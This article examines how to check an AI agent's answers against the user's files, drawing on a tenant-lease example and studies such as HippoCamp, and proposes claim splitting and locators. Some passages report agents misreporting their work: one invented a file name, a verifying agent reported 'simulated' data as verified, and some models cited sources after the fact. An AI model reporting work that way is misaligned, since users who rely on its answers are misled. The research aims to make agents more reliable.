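# Checking an AI agent's answer against the files it came from: traceability and contradiction checks

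## Agents that answer questions from a user's files

An AI agent is a large language model that calls a tool, such as a file search, reads the result, and keeps calling tools until it writes an answer. Anthropic's 2025 guide, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People give these agents access to their own documents (contracts, invoices, notes, spreadsheets) and ask questions instead of reading the files themselves.

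An agent's answers sometimes go beyond what the files support, and a user who relies on the agent instead of reading the files will have trouble noticing. Researchers have therefore proposed that software compare each statement in an answer with the files before the user sees it, and correct or withhold the answer if any statement fails the check.

Agents that answer questions from a user's files are already ordinary consumer products. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* (September 2026) describes how the company merged Cowork, its agent for carrying out whole tasks, with the normal Claude chat on two paid plans. Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer on how the newer Cowork reaches a file. The model runs in the cloud, alongside a separate virtual machine for each session. When the virtual machine needs a file stored on the user's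 device, the desktop app carries out that one tool call and passes the file along.

### The lease example

In this invented example, a tenant keeps four files in a folder and asks an agent, "What deposit does my current lease require, and when does it end?"

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| lease.pdf | The original lease: a deposit of $1,800 and an end date of 31 August 2026 |
| renewal.pdf | A later agreement: adds $200 to the deposit and extends the lease to 31 August 2027 |
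| notes.txt | A note older than the renewal: "deposit on the flat 1,800" |
| listing.pdf | A listing for another flat, with the figure $2,400 |

The right answer is $2,000 and 31 August 2027. The agent's draft answer is $1,800 and 31 August 2027.

None of the four files contains the figure $2,000. To reach it, the agent has to recognise that the $1,800 in lease.pdf and the $200 in renewal.pdf belong together, and add them. The wrong figure appears in two files, so it can seem well confirmed after a quick look through the folder.

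### How an agent works through a folder

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fully specifies a simple file agent. The model has three tools. One lists a folder and returns up to 200 names. Another searches for an exact string and returns the paths of up to 30 files that contain it. The third opens a file and returns its first 8,000 characters. The instructions tell the model to list folders to orient itself, search by keyword, read what looks relevant, answer only from the documents, and cite the paths of the files it used. After each tool call, the surrounding software adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output. The loop stops when the model writes an answer, or after 80 calls to the model.

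Given the tenant's folder, such an agent might list the four file names, search for "deposit", and find $1,800 in lease.pdf. It might then open renewal.pdf to check whether the end date has changed, find 31 August 2027, and write the draft with the new date but the old deposit. Each step is reasonable, but the agent missed the renewal's change to the deposit, even though it had the file open.

The tools' limits can also keep relevant text from the agent. If the deposit clause comes after the first 8,000 characters of a long lease, this agent can open the lease without receiving the clause. If 200 files contain the word "deposit", the search returns only 30 of their paths. An exact-string search also misses documents that use a different word for the same thing.

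Besides reading the text of files, agents can use folder structure, file names and timestamps to work out what a file is for, as Anthropic's guide points out. The name renewal.pdf and a later date suggest, but don't prove, that the file changes something in lease.pdf. According to the same guide, models recall information less accurately as the context grows during long tasks, so developers shorten it. They may delete old tool results, or have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. An agent that read the lease early in a long session may therefore write its answer from a summary of the lease.

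### One-pass retrieval

The older way to answer questions from documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form, software cuts the documents into chunks, ranks the chunks against the question, and pastes the best few into a single prompt. The model then writes the answer in one pass and cannot open another file if those chunks are the wrong ones. Some systems rank chunks by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Others use dense retrieval, which converts the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and picks the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's.

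Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 questions about a fictional company's documents, using the same model throughout. Their one-pass systems split the documents into chunks of about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gave the model the top five. With 1,144 documents, the file agent scored 77.4 out of 100 and BM25 scored 74.7, effectively a tie. The agent used about 226,000 tokens per question and BM25 about 5,800. Both scores fell as the researchers added unrelated documents, but the agent's fell faster. BM25 overtook it at around 10 million tokens, or roughly 8,000 documents. At 511,959 documents, BM25 scored 50.5 and the agent 30.7.

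At that size, the agent struggled to find the right files. On a subset of 150 questions over the full collection, it found at least one of the needed documents for 39% of questions, compared with 72% for BM25. When it did find one, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for BM25 when BM25 found one. Replacing folder browsing with a BM25 search tool raised the agent's score on the 150 questions from 36.9 to 69.4. The step-by-step approach is therefore useful if the agent can find the right files, and in a modest personal folder it usually has less to search.

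Some of the 500 questions had no answer in the documents, and the agent did worse on these than one-pass systems. Wang and colleagues observed that the one-pass systems tended to decline them, while an agent that keeps exploring can end up giving an unsupported answer.

All of these scores depend on the software around the language model as well as the model itself. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) gave agents either keyword search or vector search (a form of dense retrieval) over the same stored conversations. Keyword search generally scored higher, but the scores also depended heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Wang and colleagues also found that the harness mattered when they ran one model over one set of files in three harnesses and got scores of 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9. Some developers also train the model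 to search files. *GrepSeek* (2026) describes a compact model trained to search a collection directly with shell commands, without a conventional retriever.

### What the trace records

Developers call the record of an agent's work a trace, a transcript or a trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing* describes the traces in a working product. They contain the recorded input and output of each model response, and each tool call's name, arguments, result where one is available, and any error. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, that agent's steps appear under a separate heading. In the page's example, a main agent and two helpers produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls in a single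 97-second turn, using 252,468 tokens.

For the lease question, a trace would show whether the agent opened renewal.pdf and what text came back. It would not show why the model wrote $1,800, because a trace records the model's inputs and outputs, and several of the input passages contain that number. OpenAI builds its traces after a turn ends, and the answer can appear before the trace is ready, so a check that has to finish before the user sees the answer needs to capture the tool results as they arrive.

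### Claims, evidence and hallucination

A claim, the unit to be checked, is one self-contained statement from an answer that can be checked by itself. The agent's draft contains two claims: that the current lease requires a deposit of $1,800, and that the current lease ends on 31 August 2027. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins in which a citation follows the single word "tallest". That word can't be checked because it isn't a self-contained statement; the claim behind it is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

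File-level evidence is a named file and the page, cell, line or time span in it that bears on a claim. A locator is the machine-readable address of that evidence, such as a path and page number for a PDF or a path and cell number for a spreadsheet. The agent in Wang and colleagues' study cites only paths, so a user who wants to check an answer against a forty-page lease has to read the whole lease.

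Researchers have used the word "hallucination" to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it covered anything the source did not support. People now commonly use it for any fluent falsehood. The paper uses Sherlock Holmes to show how these definitions conflict. A model receives a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is true of the real world, but it is a hallucination if judged against the passage.

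One definition of hallucination requires whoever judges an answer to specify a reference (what counts as the truth), a view (which part of the reference the model had access to), and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). The judge then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

For questions about a user's files, it is more useful to define a hallucination slightly more widely, as content that a model states as fact although its sources do not support it. This includes claims that the sources neither support nor contradict. Suppose the agent added that the landlord must return the deposit within 21 days, which no file in the folder mentions. If the folder were the only reference, Liu and colleagues would mark the claim as unknown and not count it as a hallucination. But the tenant asked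 what the lease requires, and would assume the agent had read about the deadline there.

### True, supported and derived

An answer can have three separate properties: it is true, the files support it, and the agent got it from the files. These properties often occur together, so it is easy to test for one and assume the others.

The 21-day claim might well be true under local law, but nothing in the folder supports it. A claim can also be false even though the files support it. If the landlord had waived the extra $200 in a phone call, the files would support $2,000 when the true figure was $1,800, and checking the folder could not reveal the error. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out to measure support with an early framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which human annotators judged whether specific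 documents supported a model's statements.

Derivation concerns how the agent reached its answer. Because renewals often last a year, an agent could guess that the lease ends on 31 August 2027 and then cite renewal.pdf. The date is true and the file supports it, but the agent didn't use the file to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

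Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model can choose which passage to cite by its surface resemblance to the answer. They asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited the passage on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still available. On one set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 52 of 371 claims, about one in seven. This rate is not an estimate of how many everyday citations are bad, because ordinary files contain no planted words.

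The agent's draft about the lease has a different fault, which citations can make hard to notice. The draft can cite lease.pdf for the $1,800 deposit, with notes.txt as a second source, and renewal.pdf for the end date of 31 August 2027. A tenant who follows the links to lease.pdf and renewal.pdf will find both figures there, but the deposit is still wrong. The question was about the current lease, and lease.pdf shows only that the original lease required $1,800, an amount the renewal changed. Whether the files support a claim therefore depends on reading them together, under the rule that a later agreement overrides an earlier one on the points it changes.

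Real collections often contain documents that later ones supersede. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a known flaw in a software library is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost word for word. The note announcing the fix uses different vocabulary and ranks 420th by similarity in a collection of 2,300 documents, so a system that searches only once never shows it to the model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) presents a test built from internet technical standards that replace one another. It includes pairs of answers that cite the same old standard and differ only in the date the question asks about. The answer for the earlier date is correct because the replacement did not yet exist, while the answer for the later date is wrong.

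*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on personal file systems, proposes binding an agent's final answer to file-level evidence and looking for contradictions. A final check of a draft answer would split it into claims, give each claim a locator for a passage in the files, check that the passage supports the claim, and trace where the claim came from. It would then reduce the evidence to the smallest set that supports the answer, check the claims and the files for contradictions, and either correct the answer or decline to give one.

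## The argument that agents lack a final check

The proposal for a final check comes from HippoCamp, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) about the contents of personal computers. Yang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University released it in April 2026. They ran nine systems on it, and most got most answers wrong. After examining how the wrong answers arose, they concluded that all nine systems lacked a last stage for checking the answer against the files. They did not build such a stage, so the case for one depends on how sound their diagnosis is and on what other researchers have found in the traces of failed agents.

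### Three invented users

Yang and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people about how they organise their computers, and collected files from participants who had at least 500 of them. They merged this material into file systems for three invented users: Bei Weiwei, a graduate student who also makes videos; Adam Turner, a legal executive; and Victoria Anne Clarke, a financial analyst. The three file systems contain over 2,000 files, totalling 42.4 GB. About two-thirds of Bei's files are images, video or audio, while about four-fifths of Adam's and Victoria's are documents. Some of those documents are adapted from public ones, which the researchers added because many contracts and financial statements are confidential and so aren't kept on personal computers.

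While merging the files, the researchers looked for conflicting timelines, name collisions and broken references. They moved, edited or removed files until each user's collection was consistent. People don't usually do this to their own disks, and the tenant's folder, with its outdated note, is probably closer to what they keep. HippoCamp's scores therefore give little idea of how often a contradiction check would find a conflict between files.

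The benchmark has 581 questions of two kinds. Factual-retention questions ask for something that the files state or show. For example, one asks which photo meets the rules for a Japanese visa, so the agent has to find the rules in a PDF (45 by 45 millimetres, white background, no hat) and compare the user's photos with them. Most questions in the benchmark need only one file, but some need many. For a question about the length of Bei's last stay in Japan, the annotators listed 111 files as evidence.

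Profiling questions are about a habit, preference or way of working that is usually not stated in any single file. One example is how a user copes with stress. The answer is a morning run, except on Wednesdays, when legal-aid work gets in the way. The evidence is spread across a training plan, running logs, chat messages, diary entries, a voice memo and a photo of running gear laid out the night before.

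For each question, human annotators wrote a reference answer and listed the smallest set of files they judged sufficient to support it. They also recorded where the evidence appears in those files, such as a PDF page, a spreadsheet row, or a two-second stretch of video. The benchmark's creators want agents to give the same kind of evidence for their own answers.

### How the scoring works

Yang and colleagues scored answers and files separately. For accuracy, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compare each answer with the reference answer and return a yes or no, along with a quality score from 0 to 5. They gave it the question and both answers but not the user's files, so a correct guess earned as much credit as an answer the agent had worked out from the evidence.

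For files, they compared the set that a system retrieved or referred to with the set that the annotators had listed. Precision is the share of the system's files that are on the annotators' list. Recall is the share of the annotators' list that the system found. Retrieval F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators listed lease.pdf and renewal.pdf for the tenant's question, and the agent returned both files plus notes.txt. Recall would be 100%, precision 67% and F1 80%. But the draft answer would still be wrong, because it gives an outdated deposit of $1,800. Yang and colleagues want a final check to catch this kind of failure, where an agent has the right files but gives the wrong answer.

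### The results

Two of the nine systems used RAG. Standard RAG worked in one pass, while Self-RAG, in the version tested, also graded the passages for relevance and could rewrite the query and search again. Three were search agents. Two of these used ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, and the third was Search-R1, a model trained to search while it reasons. Three more were terminal agents, which worked in a sealed copy of the file system and had commands for listing files and fetching their text, images, metadata or original contents. The ninth was ChatGPT Agent Mode, a commercial product from OpenAI.

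| System | Profiling accuracy (%) | Profiling F1 | Factual accuracy (%) | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 48.3 | 21.0 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 30.0 | 11.1 | 48.2 | 24.6 |
| Standard RAG | 26.7 | 18.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| Terminal agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 26.4 |
| ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0 | 18.5 | 38.7 | 26.5 |
| Terminal agent, Qwen3-VL | 16.7 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
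| ReAct, Qwen3 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 28.5 | 43.1 |
| Self-RAG | 10.0 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 25.3 | 41.0 |

These figures are averages over three users whose results differ widely. ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 90.3% of factual questions correctly for Adam, whose files are mostly formal documents, but only 31.2% for Bei. Weighting every question equally, rather than every user, lowers its factual score from 62.8% to 56.8%. The profiling scores are also imprecise. For most systems, each user's score is a multiple of 5%, which implies about 20 questions per user, or 60 in total. If so, a score of 48.3% means 29 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 61%.

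ChatGPT Agent Mode took about 13 minutes per question on average, compared with five and a half seconds for standard RAG. The newest model in the table, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The argument for a final check is about how agents are built, so it could still apply to newer models, but only if it was correct for the models in the table.

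### Five ways to fail

To show how the errors arise, Yang and colleagues followed several systems through one profiling question about what the user usually does each week for their health. A correct answer draws on calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails.

Standard RAG retrieved Walmart's 2017 annual report, probably because it mentions health, and answered that the files held no relevant evidence. Search-R1 gave generic health advice although the relevant files were there. The terminal agent running GPT-5.2 made up a file name, Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt, and then reported that it could not open the file. ChatGPT Agent Mode found real health records but attributed the routine to the user's pet.

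Yang and colleagues arrange these failures as stages of a pipeline: the system retrieves the wrong files, avoids committing to the evidence it has, invents evidence, or attaches real evidence to the wrong person or animal. They add missing verification as a fifth stage. They say none of the systems had an explicit final step that rechecked whether the answer could be traced to a minimal, coherent set of evidence. They recommend a loop that traces the final answer to specific places in files and looks for internal contradictions, and they expect it to "directly address the verification deficit".

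Missing verification means that the systems lacked a component, whereas the other four items are errors that appear in answers. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier errors reached the user because this component was absent.

A final check would catch some of the four errors more easily than others. The invented health journal is the easiest, because ordinary software can look up the path and find no such file. A check could also flag the generic advice, since nothing in the files supports it as an account of the user's routine. The answer based on the pet's records is harder to catch, because the records are real and describe a weekly routine, so the check would have to identify whose routine it is. (Yang and colleagues separately recommend that agents keep track of the people and animals in a user's files.) The Walmart answer might pass, because it claims only that the files hold no evidence,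 and rechecking the retrieved report would turn up none, so catching the error requires another search.

### What the comparison can support

The direct way to measure the value of a final check is to run the same agent on the same questions with and without it, then count the wrong answers the check catches and the right answers it spoils. Other researchers have made these counts for correction steps, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without a final check. If all nine systems lacked the check, its absence can't explain why ChatGPT Agent Mode scored nearly ten times as high as Search-R1 on profiling.

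It is also uncertain whether all nine systems lacked a final check. Yang and colleagues could inspect the eight they ran themselves. The ninth, ChatGPT Agent Mode, runs on OpenAI's platform, which controls its tools and sequence of steps, so an outside researcher cannot tell whether it reviews a draft before answering. Yang and colleagues attribute its lead to how it kept listing folders, reading files and revising its guesses, which let it recover from early mistakes. This may support checking during the search, but the product also differs from the other systems in its model, its tools and the time it spends.

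Yang and colleagues cite the gap between F1 and accuracy as evidence that errors pass through unchecked. They say that F1 consistently exceeds accuracy, and from this they conclude that systems find relevant files and then fail to use them. But F1 is higher in only 7 of the 18 pairs in the table above, and in 8 of 18 in the breakdown by ability that they cite. For both the GPT-5.2 terminal agent and ChatGPT Agent Mode, accuracy is higher than F1 on both kinds of question. Yang and colleagues discuss this reversed pattern for GPT-5.2 elsewhere in the same analysis.

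Even where F1 is higher than accuracy, the difference between them doesn't measure anything. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, whereas F1 is the average overlap between the files returned and the files needed. If a question needs one file and a system returns it with four others, the system has found the right file but gets an F1 of only 33.

Recall is better evidence for their conclusion. Across all questions, the ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average of 74.5% of the files needed but answered only 33.6% of questions correctly. Standard RAG found 69.3% and answered 27.5% correctly. Many of their errors evidently arose after retrieval, although a retrieved file counts as found even if the system read the wrong page.

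ChatGPT Agent Mode shows the opposite pattern, with 55.9% of answers correct and a recall of 28.9%. Where accuracy exceeds F1, Yang and colleagues suspect that models answer from what they learned in training. That could explain some answers about Walmart's revenue, but not answers about the travel dates of an invented student. Incomplete reporting may be a better explanation, since they note that this system often left out file references. Either way, a final check that required a locator for every claim would have to find the missing evidence itself or withhold many correct answers.

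### A probable labelling error

The breakdown by ability appears to have its two main headings swapped. It splits each system's results into search, perception (reading the contents of documents, photos and recordings) and reasoning, first for profiling questions and then for factual ones. Search-R1's overall figures show the problem:

| Search-R1 | Under "profiling" | Under "factual retention" |
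|---|---|---|
| Main results | F1 10.8, accuracy 5.0 | F1 41.0, accuracy 25.3 |
| Breakdown by ability | F1 34.2, accuracy 22.1 | F1 10.1, accuracy 5.0 |

The other eight systems follow the same pattern. For all nine, the overall "factual retention" figures in the breakdown are within 3.3 points of the profiling figures in the main results. The two tables average their scores differently, so small differences are normal, but such a close match across nine systems is hard to explain unless someone swapped the headings. The same headings appear on HippoCamp's project page. The swap is inferred from the published numbers, and the raw results could disprove it.

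If it is right, it affects two of their arguments. They illustrate the failure to use evidence by contrasting Search-R1's profiling F1 of 34.2 with its profiling accuracy of 5.0. The 34.2 would belong to factual questions, where accuracy was 22.1. On profiling, Search-R1 would have an F1 of about 10 and an accuracy of 5, which would mean it mostly failed to find the files in the first place.

The paper also calls perception the most universal bottleneck, because it has the lowest accuracy of the three abilities for every system under the profiling heading. If the profiling and factual headings were swapped, perception would be the weakest ability for every system on factual questions instead, and the strongest for eight of the nine systems on profiling questions. Perception matters for the design of a final check because a check that relies on the same model to read a blurred scan or a voice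 memo may repeat the agent's misreading and approve the answer.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Studies of other agents support part of the argument more firmly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Almost all the runs came from a public collection of failures on general research questions, which agents tried to answer by browsing the web, reading files and writing code. For each run, they asked where the decisive error entered, whether anything in the trace contradicted it before the end, and whether an agent reacted.

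In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued without acting on it. For instance, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

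This resembles the tenant's agent, which had renewal.pdf open and still gave the old deposit. It also suggests that a final check could often rely on the trace alone. But the 88% comes only from failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If an agent notices a contradiction and fixes the error, the run usually succeeds and never enters the sample. Successful runs are also needed to measure how often a check raises a false alarm.

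Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs by following a written protocol with 38 fields. Wang and colleagues have no figures for how well it agrees with human annotators across those fields, but they did compare its choice of where each error began with human labels in the same collection. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had such labels. Some disagreement is natural because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, which may come later than the first error.

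Many of these systems already had some verification. Claude recorded incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 runs, meaning a check had wrongly passed the work. The underlying errors included fabricated facts, poor decisions, and a task description garbled before it reached the agents. Agents, tools or verifiers flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses to errors fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Adding a final check to such a system helps only if the check looks at the right evidence and its result changes the answer.

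Claude also judged which safeguards could have reached each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence would have reached the error in 70 of the 95 runs, more than any other safeguard. It was the most direct remedy in only 11 of them, whereas a rule that every stored fact must carry its source was the most direct in 20. These are judgments about what might have worked, since the researchers did not rerun the agents with any of the safeguards in place.

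In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that was directing the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This finding came from a text search and didn't depend on the annotator. A check inside the agent's own loop would have missed those answers, so a check meant to catch them has to run in the software that releases answers to the user.

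### Computing, seeing and answering

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the agent lacked the right value or had it and used something else. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) could tell these cases apart without relying on anyone's judgment. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry and a simulator, PHREEQC. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun every simulation an agent had set up and search everything the agent had received.

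For questions with numerical answers, they measured three rates. Build is the share of runs in which the agent's simulation produced the correct value. Exposure is the share of those runs in which the value reached the agent. Closure is the share of runs with exposure in which the agent then chose the correct option. Accuracy is the product of the three, plus the share of answers that were right although the agent never saw the correct value:

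accuracy = build × exposure × closure + unsupported correct answers

The experiment varied how the agent received the simulator's report. In one condition, the software pasted the report into the model's context. In another, it saved the report as a file and gave the agent a table of contents to help it choose which lines to read. GPT-5.2's results are below. Accuracy is calculated over all 158 questions, and the three rates over the 137 numerical ones.

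| Delivery of the report to GPT-5.2 | Build (%) | Exposure (%) | Closure (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the context | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 67.7 |
| Table of contents | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 58.0 |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 66.8 |

With the table of contents, the simulations produced the correct value about as often as before, but GPT-5.2 gave that value as its answer less often. The cause was a second file, which agents could ask the simulator to create with selected values. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the official report in 42% to 60% of runs, mostly relying on their own file instead. That file gave the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, truncated the number to 2.750, and chose the wrong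 option.

To rule out differences in the simulations themselves, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one under both conditions. Over three repeats of 131 questions, accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents (61.8%) than with the pasted report (71.2%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, skipped the report in only about one run in ten, and its overall accuracy didn't fall detectably.

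Telling the agents which file was authoritative raised closure to about 99% in all three GPT models, while telling them to round correctly did not help. The agents received the instruction about the file before they answered, so this improvement did not require a final check.

The experiment also shows how a final check could go wrong. A lenient check that compared 2.750 with the agent's own file might accept it as a shortened form of 2.75065, even though the report shows that the answer is plainly wrong. As with the tenant's two agreements, a check has to identify which file takes precedence. HippoCamp's F1 only counts retrieved files, so it cannot show whether the agent identified the right one either.

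### How often missing verification comes first

If agents failed mainly because they lack a final check, missed verification should be a common label when researchers classify failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Two language models and two groups of people reviewed the runs, and the people concentrated on cases where the models disagreed. The reviewers judged 122 of the 150 to be genuine failures by the agent.

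Problems with verification and feedback made up the largest group, at 48 of the 122 cases (39.3%), ahead of planning problems at 43 (35.2%). But this group is broad. In 36 of the 48 cases, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen continued to show no results. In 8 cases the agent stopped too early. Only 4 of the 122 cases involved missed or incorrect verification.

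This can be consistent with the Villanova finding that an independent judge could have reached 70 of 95 failures, because the two studies classified different things. Dong and colleagues labeled each run only by the earliest error that made it fail, so a run that began with a bad plan counts as a planning failure even if a final check would have caught the result. The Villanova researchers listed every safeguard that might have reached the error. Together, the results suggest that failures seldom start with a missing check, but that a check might still stop many that start elsewhere.

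The labels are fairly uncertain because the two language models agreed only moderately on the causes of failure, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The tasks also differ from answering questions about files. An agent stuck on a button needs to notice during the run, because a check on its final answer would come too late to help.

Of the 150 recorded failures in the audit, 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. Seven came from broken tasks, and in the other 16 the agent did what the task asked but the benchmark's automatic checker rejected the result. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as a failure. A final check against a user's files could make the same kind of mistake and withhold a good answer.

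### Newer tests on personal records

Later benchmarks cover newer models, though they set different tasks. *MyPCBench* (June 2026) tests whether agents can complete tasks using the bank transactions, calendar events, emails, travel bookings and work chats on a simulated user's computer. For example, an assistant that can place a food order should also be able to find out which restaurant the user orders from every Friday.

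According to Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results up to 15 July, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of the tasks perfectly and GPT-5.6-sol completed 55.4%. *AGORA* (2026) contains 362 questions about 9,664 documents in workplace archives, and the best of eight models answered 59.4% correctly. These percentages can't be compared with HippoCamp's 48.3% because the files, tasks and scoring all differ.

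In *MyPCBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of tasks perfectly but earned 88.8% on the scoring rubric, so many of its failed tasks were probably close to complete. The tenant's draft is also partly right, and a check that passes or fails the whole answer would reject its correct end date along with the wrong deposit.

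## Splitting an answer into claims and pointing each to a place in a file

The first part of a final check takes the question, the draft answer and the trace, and produces a table. Each row contains one claim and a locator for the passage that is supposed to support it. Ordinary software can then test part of each row without interpreting the text, for example by checking that the file exists and contains the quoted words.

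Suppose the tenant's agent drafts the answer "It requires $1,800 and ends on 31 August 2027." A reader can't check this sentence without the question, which shows that "it" is the current lease and the $1,800 is a deposit.

### Turning sentences into claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research that extracts claims in four stages:

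1. Software cuts the answer into sentences and attaches context to each one, such as the question and the preceding sentences.
2. A language model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable, and removes unverifiable parts such as opinions from the others.
3. The model looks for wording with more than one possible meaning and decides whether the question and context settle it.
4. The model breaks each remaining sentence into claims that make sense alone. It puts words that it inferred from the context in square brackets, because they are less reliable than words from the sentence itself.

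For the tenant's draft, the output would be the two claims from earlier, with "the current lease" in brackets both times.

The third stage handles ambiguous sentences such as "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the context doesn't settle which, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even if part of it is clear. That avoids checking a claim that the answer never made. But in a final check, a sentence with no extracted claims would reach the user unchecked, so the software should mark it as unverified.

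A claim can also read well but lack a qualifier from its source. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and wrongly mark the claim false. To test whether missing context affects the verdict, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for both versions, and see whether the verdicts differ. In the lease draft, dropping "current" turns the claim into "the lease requires a deposit of $1,800", which lease.pdf fully supports.

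On 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the original sentence and its context, and the claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable details. Another method, VeriScore, produced claims that followed from the source about as often (99.2%) but covered only 56.1% of the details. Omissions are serious in a final check because details left out of the claims don't get checked. All of these figures come from one model, GPT-4o, which extracted the claims and also did most of the scoring.

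Two smaller reviews by hand also found few errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers about veterinary medicine, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Five of these slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits barely changed the average score, but the average doesn't show how much a single answer is affected. In the tenant's case, losing one word is enough to hide the error.

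### How finely to split

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show this with "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state, and then into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". For this reason, they did not evaluate how finely claims were split.

If an answer is split too little, a false part can be accepted because another part is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that the verifier tended to accept multi-part statements on partial evidence when they were left whole. The tenant's draft would face this risk because its end date is right.

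Splitting a claim in the wrong way can make checking less accurate than leaving it whole. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested two splitting methods with three small open models on four fact-checking datasets. The first method sorted each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. It lowered accuracy by as much as 27.6 percentage points compared with judging the claim whole, because a fragment judged alone loses the context of the full claim. The second split each claim into as many facts as it contained. It lowered accuracy by at most 7.4 points and raised it in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

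Dey and Collomosse also used a separate model to judge how often the evidence behind a "supported" verdict implied the claim. This share was higher with the second method in all 12 combinations. A final check has to show the user its evidence, so this gain may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

They also describe a fault they call patchwork, in which each part of a claim has support in some document, but the documents describe different situations. The tenant's draft has this fault because no agreement combined the deposit and the end date that the draft gives.

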